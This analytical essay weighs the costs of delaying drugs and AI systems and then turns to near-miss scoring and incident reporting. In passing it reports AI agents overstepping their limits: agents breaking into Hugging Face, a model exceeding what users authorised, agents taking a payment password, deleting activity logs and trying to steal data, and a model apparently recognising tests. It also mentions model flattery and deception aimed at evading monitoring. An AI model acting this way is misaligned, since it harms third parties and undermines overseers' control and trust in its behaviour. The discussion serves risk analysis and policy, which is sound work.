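Fear of blame probably made the FDA too cautious. Schmidt and Miller both describe it, and the agency moved faster when patients could protest. But fear can't explain all the slowness. According to Mulligan, the median generic drug took 42 months to get approval in 2015, even though generics are copies of medicines that patients have already used for years and were unlikely to include another thalidomide. A backlog of thousands of applications is a more likely explanation, and Kazman was too quick to say that the FDA's problems had nothing to do with its budget. Money alone was not enough, though. Congress introduced fees for generics in 2012, and the median still rose from 32 months that year to 42 in 2015.

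The evidence that delays in drug approval cause losses is much stronger than the evidence on their size, and nobody has a reliable total for the deaths. Peltzman estimated losses of hundreds of millions of dollars a year from delay under the 1960s law, and Philipson estimated losses in the billions from the slow reviews before 1992. Death counts for single drugs are less reliable than these estimates because they depend on guesses about who would have taken the drug.

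A large loss also doesn't prove that reviewers were wrong to wait, since they had to decide before they knew how a drug would turn out. An unbiased regulator would compare the expected losses from approving and from waiting, and would sometimes hold back a drug that later proved excellent. Promising drugs do fail, and the FDA has published a list of some that did well in mid-sized trials but disappointed in large ones. The beta blocker decision is hard to judge by this standard. It was reasonable to request the tumour studies in 1967, but the case for waiting became much weaker once trials showed that the drugs saved lives.

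The delay to valproate, an epilepsy drug, is harder to defend. When its American sponsor applied to begin trials in December 1974, doctors abroad had been prescribing it for several years and already preferred it for certain kinds of epilepsy. The FDA did not give it priority and approved it only in 1978. Yet thalidomide had also been sold abroad for about three years when Kelsey received the application, so the FDA would have approved it too under a rule of trusting foreign experience. But reviewers could have seen at the time that patients lost more by waiting for valproate, because some people with epilepsy had nothing else that worked as well, while people who couldn't get thalidomide could take another sedative.

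## Which costs go unseen when the product is an AI system?

Drug regulators rarely hear about the victims of delay, but people inside an AI company can usually see the losses from waiting more easily than the harm prevented. The losses that go unseen therefore depend on who makes the decision. The table compares an AI company, a government licensor (the United States does not yet license frontier AI models) and the operator of a driverless taxi service.

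| Who decides | What they see | What they seldom see | What people blame them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Lost sales, idle staff and a shrinking lead | Harm that a hold prevented, and benefits that outsiders lost | A late launch, or an accident after a launch |
| Government licensor | Harm from systems it approved | People whom a delayed system would have helped | Approving a system that does harm |
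| Robotaxi operator | Every crash involving its cars | Crashes that human drivers would have had instead | A crash that a human driver would have avoided |

The company's figures leave out part of the delay cost too. If a hospital would pay $1 million for a system that saves it $3 million, cancelling the system costs the developer $1 million in sales and the hospital $2 million. The hospital's loss is a public delay cost that doesn't appear in the developer's forecast. A company that counts only its own losses ignores one reason to release a system and one reason to hold it, so it could err in either direction.

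An agency that licenses AI might also face more pressure to approve than you would expect from the drug table. Patients who would benefit from an unapproved drug often don't know it exists, but a developer waiting for a licence can track the delay, calculate what each week costs, and has the money to complain.

### Deaths while waiting for driverless cars

The best-known estimate of what the public loses when an AI system is delayed concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In almost all the futures they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

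As a simplified example, suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, and driverless cars could replace all of them at once. Cars that are 10% safer would save 10 lives a year, so waiting five years for better ones would lead to 50 more deaths. But the early cars would still kill 90 people a year, and the public might turn against them. Cars that are 90% safer would save 90 lives a year compared with human drivers, so a backlash that postponed them by seven months would cancel the gain from starting early.

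RAND had to assume how safe the cars would be, but there is now crash data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The American road death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

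If the injury figure is right, every month that a city keeps such cars off its streets probably results in some injuries that the cars would have prevented, and the people injured will never know this.

### Why an operator may reject a safer system

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, describe a September 2023 report which found that robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, caused 94% fewer accidents in San Francisco than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet and causing critical injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. It gave up on them about a year later.

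Lehner and Yeo, of the MITRE Corporation, a research nonprofit, call this a *counterfactual miss*, meaning a bad outcome that would not have happened if a person had made the decision. A *counterfactual hit* is a good outcome that a person alone would not have achieved. They use a model to explain how misses can lead a decision-maker to give up a system that does more good than harm.

Their worked example is a clinic where doctors use AI to help find cancer in medical images. All the numbers are invented, and the last column scores what each case is worth to the clinic if somebody finds out that the AI made the difference.

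| What changes when the doctor uses AI | Cases per 1,000 patients | Chance that anyone finds out | Score per discovered case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor finds a cancer they would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 |
| The doctor misses a cancer they would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 |
| The doctor raises a new false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 |
| The doctor avoids a false alarm | 90 | 1% | +5 |

Patients clearly gain from the AI, since doctors miss 40 cancers instead of 55 and raise 160 false alarms instead of 180. The clinic's ordinary score for right and wrong diagnoses rises from 180 to 400 points per 1,000 patients. But the clinic also has to account for blame. When it reviews missed cancers, it discovers 8 of the 10 misses the AI caused and loses 240 points. It almost never reviews correct diagnoses, so it discovers on average only 0.25 of the 25 extra cancers found, which adds about one point.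 With false alarms included, the net penalty is 248 points. The clinic is therefore better off without the AI, because using it leaves 152 points instead of 180.

The result depends heavily on whether the clinic learns about the successes. If it learned of about 24% of the extra cancers found with the AI, instead of 1%, and nothing else changed, it would break even. The clinic could get closer to 24% by asking doctors to record their own reading before they look at the AI's.

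The model fits Cruise only partly. Safety averages seem to have had little influence on California's decision, as Lehner and Yeo point out, but the state's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which would have been a good reason to suspend its permits whatever its crash rate. There is also good reason to worry more about one strange crash by a machine than about one by a person, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and may repeat the mistake, while a human driver's odd mistake is little evidence of how others will drive. That can justify taking the cars off the road while engineers find the fault, but it is a much weaker argument for abandoning them.

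### Bostrom's estimate of how long to wait

The largest claims about unseen victims concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it could. But superintelligence might also cure ageing and disease, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

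The simplest version of the model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends mostly on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

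People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the fuller model, everyone has a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of disaster falls at a constant rate r. A longer wait makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. Setting the gain from a little more waiting equal to the loss gives the risk at which to launch:

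acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the acceptable risk is about 19%. The first column of results below comes from this formula, and the other columns give waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Wait if risk is now 5% | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
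|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, it is best to launch despite an enormous risk when safety work is slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. People who value the near future more than the distant future should wait longer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and if the risk is 50% and safety isn't improving, they should never launch.

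Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, because they can then test it directly. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage, although that model was far from the kind of system Bostrom has in mind.

A hold contributes to the 170,000 deaths a day only if it postpones the cures, and even then the loss comes later, when the cures would have arrived. Delaying a coding agent by six weeks may postpone them by much less than six weeks, or not at all. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the daily deaths by the 42 days of an ordinary hold and attribute the resulting 7.1 million deaths to it.

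The model also covers only people alive today. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out all future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing and whose interests Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to. Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble for the whole world without the consent of a solid majority of its people, a subject Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

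The strange results come partly from averaging. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can also represent the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would pass the test, though hardly anyone would accept it. It passes because 1,400 years for each of the other 3% averages 42 years per person across the whole population. The paper allows for people who value extra years less once they have many, which makes them more cautious, but the changes are modest in most cases.

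Bostrom presents the person-centred view as one way of looking at the question and writes that the analysis alone does not support any policy. Haggstrom considers this a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion that politicians might take literally. The paper makes its limits clear, and its subtitle refers to "existing people". Still, its most useful result is the weaker one that waiting has victims too. The number of years to wait depends on an unprecedented lifespan and a risk that nobody can measure.

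Waiting would affect people unequally. In the model, people who are old or seriously ill gain most from an early launch because they may not live to see a late one, while healthy young people have more time to wait for a safer system. A company that chooses one launch date for everyone therefore favors one group over the other.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

On 6 October 2026 the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton proposed on a podcast that AI developers should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his comparison with drugs. Hinton said a company can't put a new drug on the market without persuading the FDA, which takes something like a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

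According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton thinks AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education to stop developing it, but he wants the burden of proof to move from the public to the developer. He guessed that there might be only a year or two before things got much worse, because companies increasingly use AI to improve AI.

People have argued for years about FDA-style approval for AI, though Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, calls the idea new. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay published earlier in 2026, mentions a 2023 criticism of an "FDA for algorithms" by the same writers. The essay came after Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff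 soon softened the message, praising innovators over bureaucracy. So there was strong pressure to approve models before any licensor existed.

The essay applies the "invisible graveyard" argument to AI. A slow drug approval deprives patients of one treatment, while a slow approval of a general-purpose model could hold up diagnosis, drug discovery, fraud detection and cybersecurity at once. Start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers and long delays. The essay also argues that requiring approval for a system that produces speech might violate the First Amendment. It instead favors voluntary testing, shared standards, rapid responses to specific threats and early access for people who defend computer networks.

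The point about small companies is strong. If approval cost anything like the billion dollars Hinton mentions for a drug, only a handful of developers could pay it. A regulator could reduce the problem by reviewing only the most capable models, which start-ups and universities rarely build. The breadth of AI's uses is less decisive than it looks, because a fault in a general-purpose model can also spread across all of them. The essay doesn't estimate how many people a delay would harm, so it can't show that this harm would exceed the harm a review might prevent.

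Whether the experience with drugs is a good guide depends on what happens after a mistaken release.

### When a release can be undone

A doctor can stop prescribing a drug, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Being able to stop matters because some harms appear only when people use a product. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models what an ideal planner should do in that case.

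Suppose a system brings $10 million of benefits a month, with a 30% chance that it also does $40 million of harm a month. The expected harm is $12 million a month, so a month's use loses $2 million on average, and a planner who considered only that month would refuse release. Suppose also that a full release would reveal any harm within the first month, and the planner could then withdraw the system. The planner would keep it for a second month only if it was harmless, so the second month adds a 70% chance of gaining $10 million, or $7 million on average. Over both months, release gains $5 million on average. The highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 25% to 40%, because the first month's use shows whether the system is harmful.

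If nobody can withdraw the system, the harm continues into the second month and the expected result is a loss of $4 million. A limited release may still be worthwhile. With a 28% chance of harm, the planner in this example would do best to release the system to about 43% of users first, then extend it to everyone if no harm appeared.

Gans contrasts this with an earlier model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which people learn about harm as time passes, for instance through laboratory tests, so nobody needs to release a system to find out whether it is dangerous. If the release would be irreversible, there is good reason to wait.

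AI developers learn from both testing and public use. OpenAI's tests caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the flattery in the GPT-4o update was exposed only by public use. The company could quickly undo that update, and a small, reversible release makes sense in such cases. If models get better at recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have done, laboratory evidence will become less reliable and information from real use more valuable. But real use can also mislead. In the adoption model, full adoption always exposes the harm, but in practice a theft of data might go unnoticed for months, and withdrawing a system does not undo what it did in the first month.

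### Who is delayed when a model stays closed

Developers can't withdraw an *open-weight* model, one whose learned settings anyone may download and run, because people keep their copies. This looks like a strong argument for caution, and Commey (2026) asks in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* whom that caution would hold back.

Commey's model is about AI that people can use for both attack and defence, such as a system that finds weaknesses in software. If the developer keeps the system closed, a government or a well-funded criminal group might steal it, copy its abilities or use a foreign rival. Volunteers who maintain free software may have no such options. Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of these attackers would have one, compared with 50% of defenders,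 so keeping the system closed would delay defenders more.

But most less capable attackers would never get a substitute on their own, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit. Commey therefore compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders a head start before releasing it, releasing it immediately with safeguards, and releasing it with hardly any. Safeguards deter some casual misuse, though skilled users can remove them.

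Under the initial assumptions, giving defenders a head start comes out best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. It helps only if defenders use the time, so a long period of restricted access may look cautious but protect almost nobody. If defenders need about five months on average to put the model to use, and attackers need just over a year to find a substitute, a defender has a 72% chance of being ready before both the attackers and a public release 1.7 years later. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance is only 11% with a year's head start.

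Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for continued control rose to 32.3% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one. The model can't determine which policy a developer should choose, but it does show what to find out first: how quickly each group could get something similar, and how quickly defenders would use it.

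Drug regulators rarely have this problem. If a hostile government gets a new heart drug before American patients do, its having the drug does not harm those patients.

### Bystanders, disasters and short product lives

Some critics of the FDA would let patients decide for themselves whether to risk an unproven drug. This would suit AI much less well, because the person who chooses the system is often not the one it harms. The pedestrian injured by a Cruise taxi in San Francisco had not chosen to use it, and Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI's agents to test its security. Drugs can also harm people who didn't choose them, as thalidomide harmed children whose mothers had taken it. Bystanders' interests are a reason for someone other than the buyer and seller to take part in the decision, but those interests don't always favour a hold, since pedestrians gain if a robotaxi replaces a worse driver.

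The size of the worst case matters more. A bad drug can injure only the people who take it and their children, but an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic could harm millions of people who had never used it. Suppose each of 1,000 releases brings $100 million of benefits, but one of them also causes a $200 billion disaster. The average release then does $200 million of harm, for a net loss of $100 million. There is a 90% chance that the first 100 releases would not include the disaster, so the loss could easily go unnoticed.

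A company may give too little weight to such a disaster even if it knows the odds. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that in a $200 billion disaster, and other people bear the remaining $150 billion. This is the best argument for a licensor, since a company that considers only its own losses would take too much risk. The licensor still has to give evidence for the one in 1,000. Bostrom's 1,400 years can dominate a calculation as easily as an imagined catastrophe can, and both deserve the same suspicion.

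A fixed review period is more costly for AI models because they have short lives. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that drugs take 10–15 years to develop and register, while many models last only 10–15 months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of those years are spent on research and trials rather than the FDA's review. Even so, a 10-month review, the agency's target for ordinary cases, would take up most of a model's life. AI testers can work much faster. SecureBio finished its report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access to the model.

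If developers could build the next model during a 10-month review, people would still get each model for its full 12 months, only later. For 10 months out of every 12, they would be using a model one generation behind the newest. The public cost of delay is the difference between those two models, which grows with the pace of progress. When a single model is held, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, rapid replacement limits the loss.

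But replacing models quickly also makes it harder to learn from their use. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades, long enough for rare side effects to be discovered. If an AI model causes a harm that takes two years to appear, such as a gradual loss of skill among the people who rely on it, its developer may have replaced it by then. Researchers will then have to work out whether its successors cause the same harm.

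## What can near misses show about harm that was avoided?

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. People can find out what went wrong in a near miss and how far it went, because it actually happened, unlike the launch of an AI system that was held back. They still have to estimate what would have followed if one or two more things had gone wrong, but that requires less guesswork than imagining a whole launch.

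### Safeguards, luck and limited harm

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's email tries to send 50,000 customer records to a stranger. If a filter on the company's network blocks the message, a safeguard has prevented the harm. If the filter is off but the message isn't delivered because the agent mistyped the address, the company has been lucky. If ten records reach the stranger before an employee stops the transfer, the company has had an incident with limited harm. It can observe what happened to those ten customers, but it can only estimate what would have happened to the other 49,990.

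The agent has the same fault in every version, but a repeat would be much more dangerous in some versions than in others. If the filter stops 99 of every 100 such messages, the next one has a 1% chance of getting through. If the filter stays off and the only thing that stops a message is a mistyped address, which happens one time in 20, the chance is 95%.

Organisations define *near miss* differently. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, uses a narrower definition, in which "only a fortuitous break in the chain of events" prevents the injury. A hospital that applied this strictly would leave out errors that a routine check caught, so its total would not be comparable with that of a hospital that counts every caught error.

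### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no shared system for passing on such warnings. Flying's *ASRS* describes this gap as the reason for creating one. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

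Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report their own or others' mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's analysts study the report and remove everything that could identify the people involved. According to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, they then send the top strip of the form back to the reporter as proof of filing and destroy the original.

The FAA can punish pilots, but a regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids it from using these reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. People who file within 10 days can also avoid a penalty for certain violations, as AVweb's *ASRS* explains.

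This gives people a good reason to report mistakes that nobody else would have noticed, but once NASA has destroyed the original report, investigators can't ask the reporter more questions. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to pick up weak signals and generate hypotheses, and says it is not a "Big Data" system. If 40 pilots report a confusing runway sign, the FAA can inspect the sign, but it can't conclude that the sign confuses twice as many pilots as one that drew 20 reports.

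### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to estimate how close an event at a reactor came to disaster, meaning damage to the core, which holds the nuclear fuel. An expert group recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse *precursors*, events that could have led to such damage. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage, and the NRC then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

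The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Power plants must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns. Idaho National Laboratory reads the reports and screens out about 85% of them. If an event needs detailed analysis, an NRC analyst uses a computer model of that plant. The model includes *event trees*. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works.

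The analyst changes the model to match the event. Equipment that failed counts as failed, but the remaining safeguards keep a chance of failing, even if they worked during the event. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the branches that end in core damage.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's power and the first of its two emergency generators fails to start. The second one works, but it fails 3% of the time, and if it had failed, there was a 10% chance that the crew would not have restored power soon enough. The conditional probability of core damage is:

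0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003

If the first generator had been in working order, with its own 3% chance of failing, the figure would have been 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.00009. Its failure made the power cut about 33 times more dangerous.

A fault can also go unnoticed while a plant runs normally. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a broken generator adds 4 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage and stays broken for 90 days, it adds about 1 in 100,000 over that period.

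The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally calls an event a precursor if its estimated chance of causing core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. Operators cooled the reactor with other pumps, but the NRC estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of causing core damage.

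The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check on the method. The probabilities of core damage for the 28 events between June 1973 and January 1979 add up to about 0.9, and one reactor, at Three Mile Island, suffered core damage shortly afterwards. The probabilities for the 21 events between May 1979 and February 2002 add up to about 0.11, and no American power reactor suffered core damage in those years.

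That is a good match, but the test was not demanding. Browns Ferry and one other event, at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, account for 0.7 of the 0.9. With the same probabilities, there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the 28 events would cause core damage. The programme also began after Three Mile Island, so analysts scored the earlier events knowing how they had ended and what a real accident looked like.

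A near miss can be important even if its score is low. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open, and the NRC later put the chance of core damage at only 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators did not realise it for more than two hours. The Davis-Besse event would have been most useful as a warning about such valves.

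Scores are still much more informative than a count. According to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Avoiding half of the 72 smaller ones would have cut the count by nearly half but the risk by less than a fifth.

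### Scoring near misses with AI

An AI developer could score its near misses in a similar way. In this invented example, a company has four in a year.

| Near miss | What else would have had to go wrong | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets hold of a password for the payment system | The spending limit fails (20%) and accountants miss the payment (50%) | 0.10 |
| A filter against misuse is off for two days | The second filter fails (10%) and reviewers miss the misuse (20%) | 0.02 |
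| An agent deletes part of its activity log | The backup log fails (4%) and the agent is doing something harmful (50%) | 0.02 |
| A contractor can open a folder containing a model's weights | The contractor copies them (5%) and nobody notices (20%) | 0.01 |

The expected number of harmful events is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.15. If the same four situations happened 100 times, the company would expect about 15 harmful events. The password accounts for two-thirds of the total, so the payment system is probably the best place to start improving.

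The probabilities are estimates. If each one is five times too high, the total should be 0.03, and if each is five times too low, it should be 0.75. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but the company might make the same mistake every time, for example by overrating the staff meant to notice trouble. The NRC has decades of records on pumps and generators, but a developer has much less evidence for estimating how often a new monitor will miss the behaviour of a new model.

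Multiplying the chances can also make a near miss look safer than it was. The filter example gives 10% × 20% = 2% only if the reviewers are no more likely to miss misuse that got past the second filter than any other misuse. If they miss everything that the filter misses, the answer is 10%. This matters especially when somebody is trying to cause harm. One generator is no more likely to fail because the other is under repair, but a criminal or a capable agent may look for a time when a safeguard is down. The NRC's programme excludes security events.

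The company also can't report the 0.15 as harm it prevented, because that figure measures how close it came to causing harm. With the spending limit, the stolen password had a 10% chance of leading to serious harm. Without the limit, the chance would have been 50%, so the limit reduced the expected number of harmful events by 0.40. A company with no spending limit would have had a worse near miss, and therefore a higher total, while preventing less harm.

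### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Many safety managers learned that they could prevent serious accidents by reducing minor ones. The idea comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American safety pioneer who wrote in 1931 that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If the ratio were fixed, a company could estimate from its near misses how many serious injuries to expect.

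Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the research behind Heinrich's ratio and could not. Heinrich also changed his description of that research without explanation. In the first edition of his book, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were similar, and in the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he said the ratio came from more than 5,000 cases. Manuele doubts that such data ever existed, since companies rarely kept files on accidents that hurt nobody.

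The "major" injuries in Heinrich's ratio also include less serious ones than many people think. He counted an injury as major if the employer reported it to an insurer or to the state, which included almost anything that needed more than first aid. And no single ratio could fit every kind of accident. Manuele points out that Heinrich's would give a worker who falls from the tenth floor a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

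Insurance figures quoted by Manuele suggest that serious injuries don't fall at the same rate as minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, American workplace injury claims became less common, but claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

A weaker version of Heinrich's idea has better support. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from 27,446 American mines to test whether the accidents a mine reported in one year predicted a death there the next year. Each extra event without an injury raised the odds of a death by 8%. But larger mines have more accidents of every kind, and the increase fell to 2% after the researchers allowed for hours worked and other accidents. At that rate, 10 extra events would raise the odds by about 22%.

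Permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths more strongly, multiplying the odds of a death by 1.37 after the same adjustments. Less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the number of working days lost to injuries, deaths became more likely as the total rose, so the pattern depends partly on how researchers measure severity.

Events that hurt nobody predicted deaths when many injuries did not, probably because mines had to report these events only if they were dangerous in themselves, such as explosions, roof falls and fires that burned for more than half an hour. Manuele also accepts that frequent accidents may warn of severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy. For an AI company, this suggests that an agent's attempts to get around access controls are a better warning of a break-in than a much larger number of rude or inaccurate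 answers.

### Near misses that make people feel safer

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they treat them as successes. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. They argue that this extra information makes a danger feel smaller than the statistics imply, which leads people to take more risk.

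Near misses can justify some reassurance when the level of risk is uncertain. Suppose an agent's shortcut causes serious harm either 10% or 50% of the time, and nobody knows which. Three uses without harm are almost six times as likely if the true figure is 10% (73% against 12.5%), so they are evidence that the shortcut is less dangerous. But if tests have already established that the figure is 50%, three uses without harm don't make the fourth any safer.

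The way people describe a near miss also matters. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which the researchers call a "resilient" near miss, underestimated subsequent dangers. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. A safety team could write that a filter blocked all 40 of an agent's attempts to steal data, or that an agent tried to steal data 40 times with only one filter to stop it. Both are true, but the first could make the company's leaders too comfortable. Including the filter's failure rate would help them judge the danger.

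A change in the number of reported near misses is hard to interpret too. Suppose a company has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The next year it protects people who report, and staff report 40% of 150 near misses, or 60. Reports have tripled even though near misses have fallen by a quarter. If a manager punished the safety team for the increase, staff would soon report fewer near misses.

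Even the NRC, which can compel plants to report, does not get a report of every fault. One of its 10 precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding on a fault for which the plant had issued no report. The NRC also added earthquakes to its analyses of faulty equipment in 2018 and high winds in 2020, so the same fault can get a higher score now than it would have in 2015.

### What AI developers have to report

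California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, passed in 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
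- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

The fourth is closer to a near miss. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule doesn't cover deception during a test designed to bring it out. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law gives them 72 hours.

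The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

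Under the California and EU definitions, a danger that testers catch before release usually doesn't count. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what users had authorised, but that finding involved no death, injury or damage. Deception by a model during ordinary work inside the company might count in California, even before release, if it was serious enough.

A regulator that relies on these definitions will therefore hear about many of the worst failures but few of the near misses that come before them. Aviation's system instead collects near misses and leaves accidents to investigators. An AI regulator could combine the two by requiring reports of serious incidents and letting staff report near misses in confidence to a separate body. Most near-miss reports would probably be minor, as they are at the NRC, so the body would need people to sort them.

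### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. This was an incident rather than a near miss, because the unauthorized access was itself a harm. It was also a warning, because similar access could have led to much worse. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with a popular one could have affected many of them.

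The break-in itself doesn't show the size of that wider harm. Estimating it requires first deciding what else might have happened. The harm the same agents would have done with more time depends on what they were trying to achieve and how soon someone would have stopped them. The harm criminals could do with similar agents depends on who can get them and how well other companies defend themselves. These estimates could easily be very different, so a figure means little unless the estimator specifies which harm it covers.

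The break-in is more useful as evidence of how likely such events are. Suppose that before July someone was 99% sure that the yearly chance of a break-in like this was 1 in 10,000, and thought there was a 1% chance that it was 1 in 10. A break-in is 1,000 times as likely at the higher rate, so afterwards they should be about 91% sure that the higher rate is correct. One event can't establish the true rate, but it can rule out the claim that the risk was negligible. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the break-in, so the risk may have been lower since then, but the July event isn't evidence of how much lower.

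## How can prevented harm be estimated?

To estimate how much harm a hold prevented, a company needs a stand-in for the launch that didn't happen. The best stand-in is a group of cases that nobody reviewed but that are otherwise the same. The table ranks five ways to find one, starting with the strongest.

| Method | What it compares | What it assumes | Could a frontier developer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
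| Random assignment | Cases that chance sends to review and cases that it doesn't | There are many cases, and one group doesn't affect the other | For users, tasks and small updates, but hardly for whole models |
| Staged release | Users who get a system early and users who are still waiting | Without the system, both groups would have changed by the same amount | Yes |
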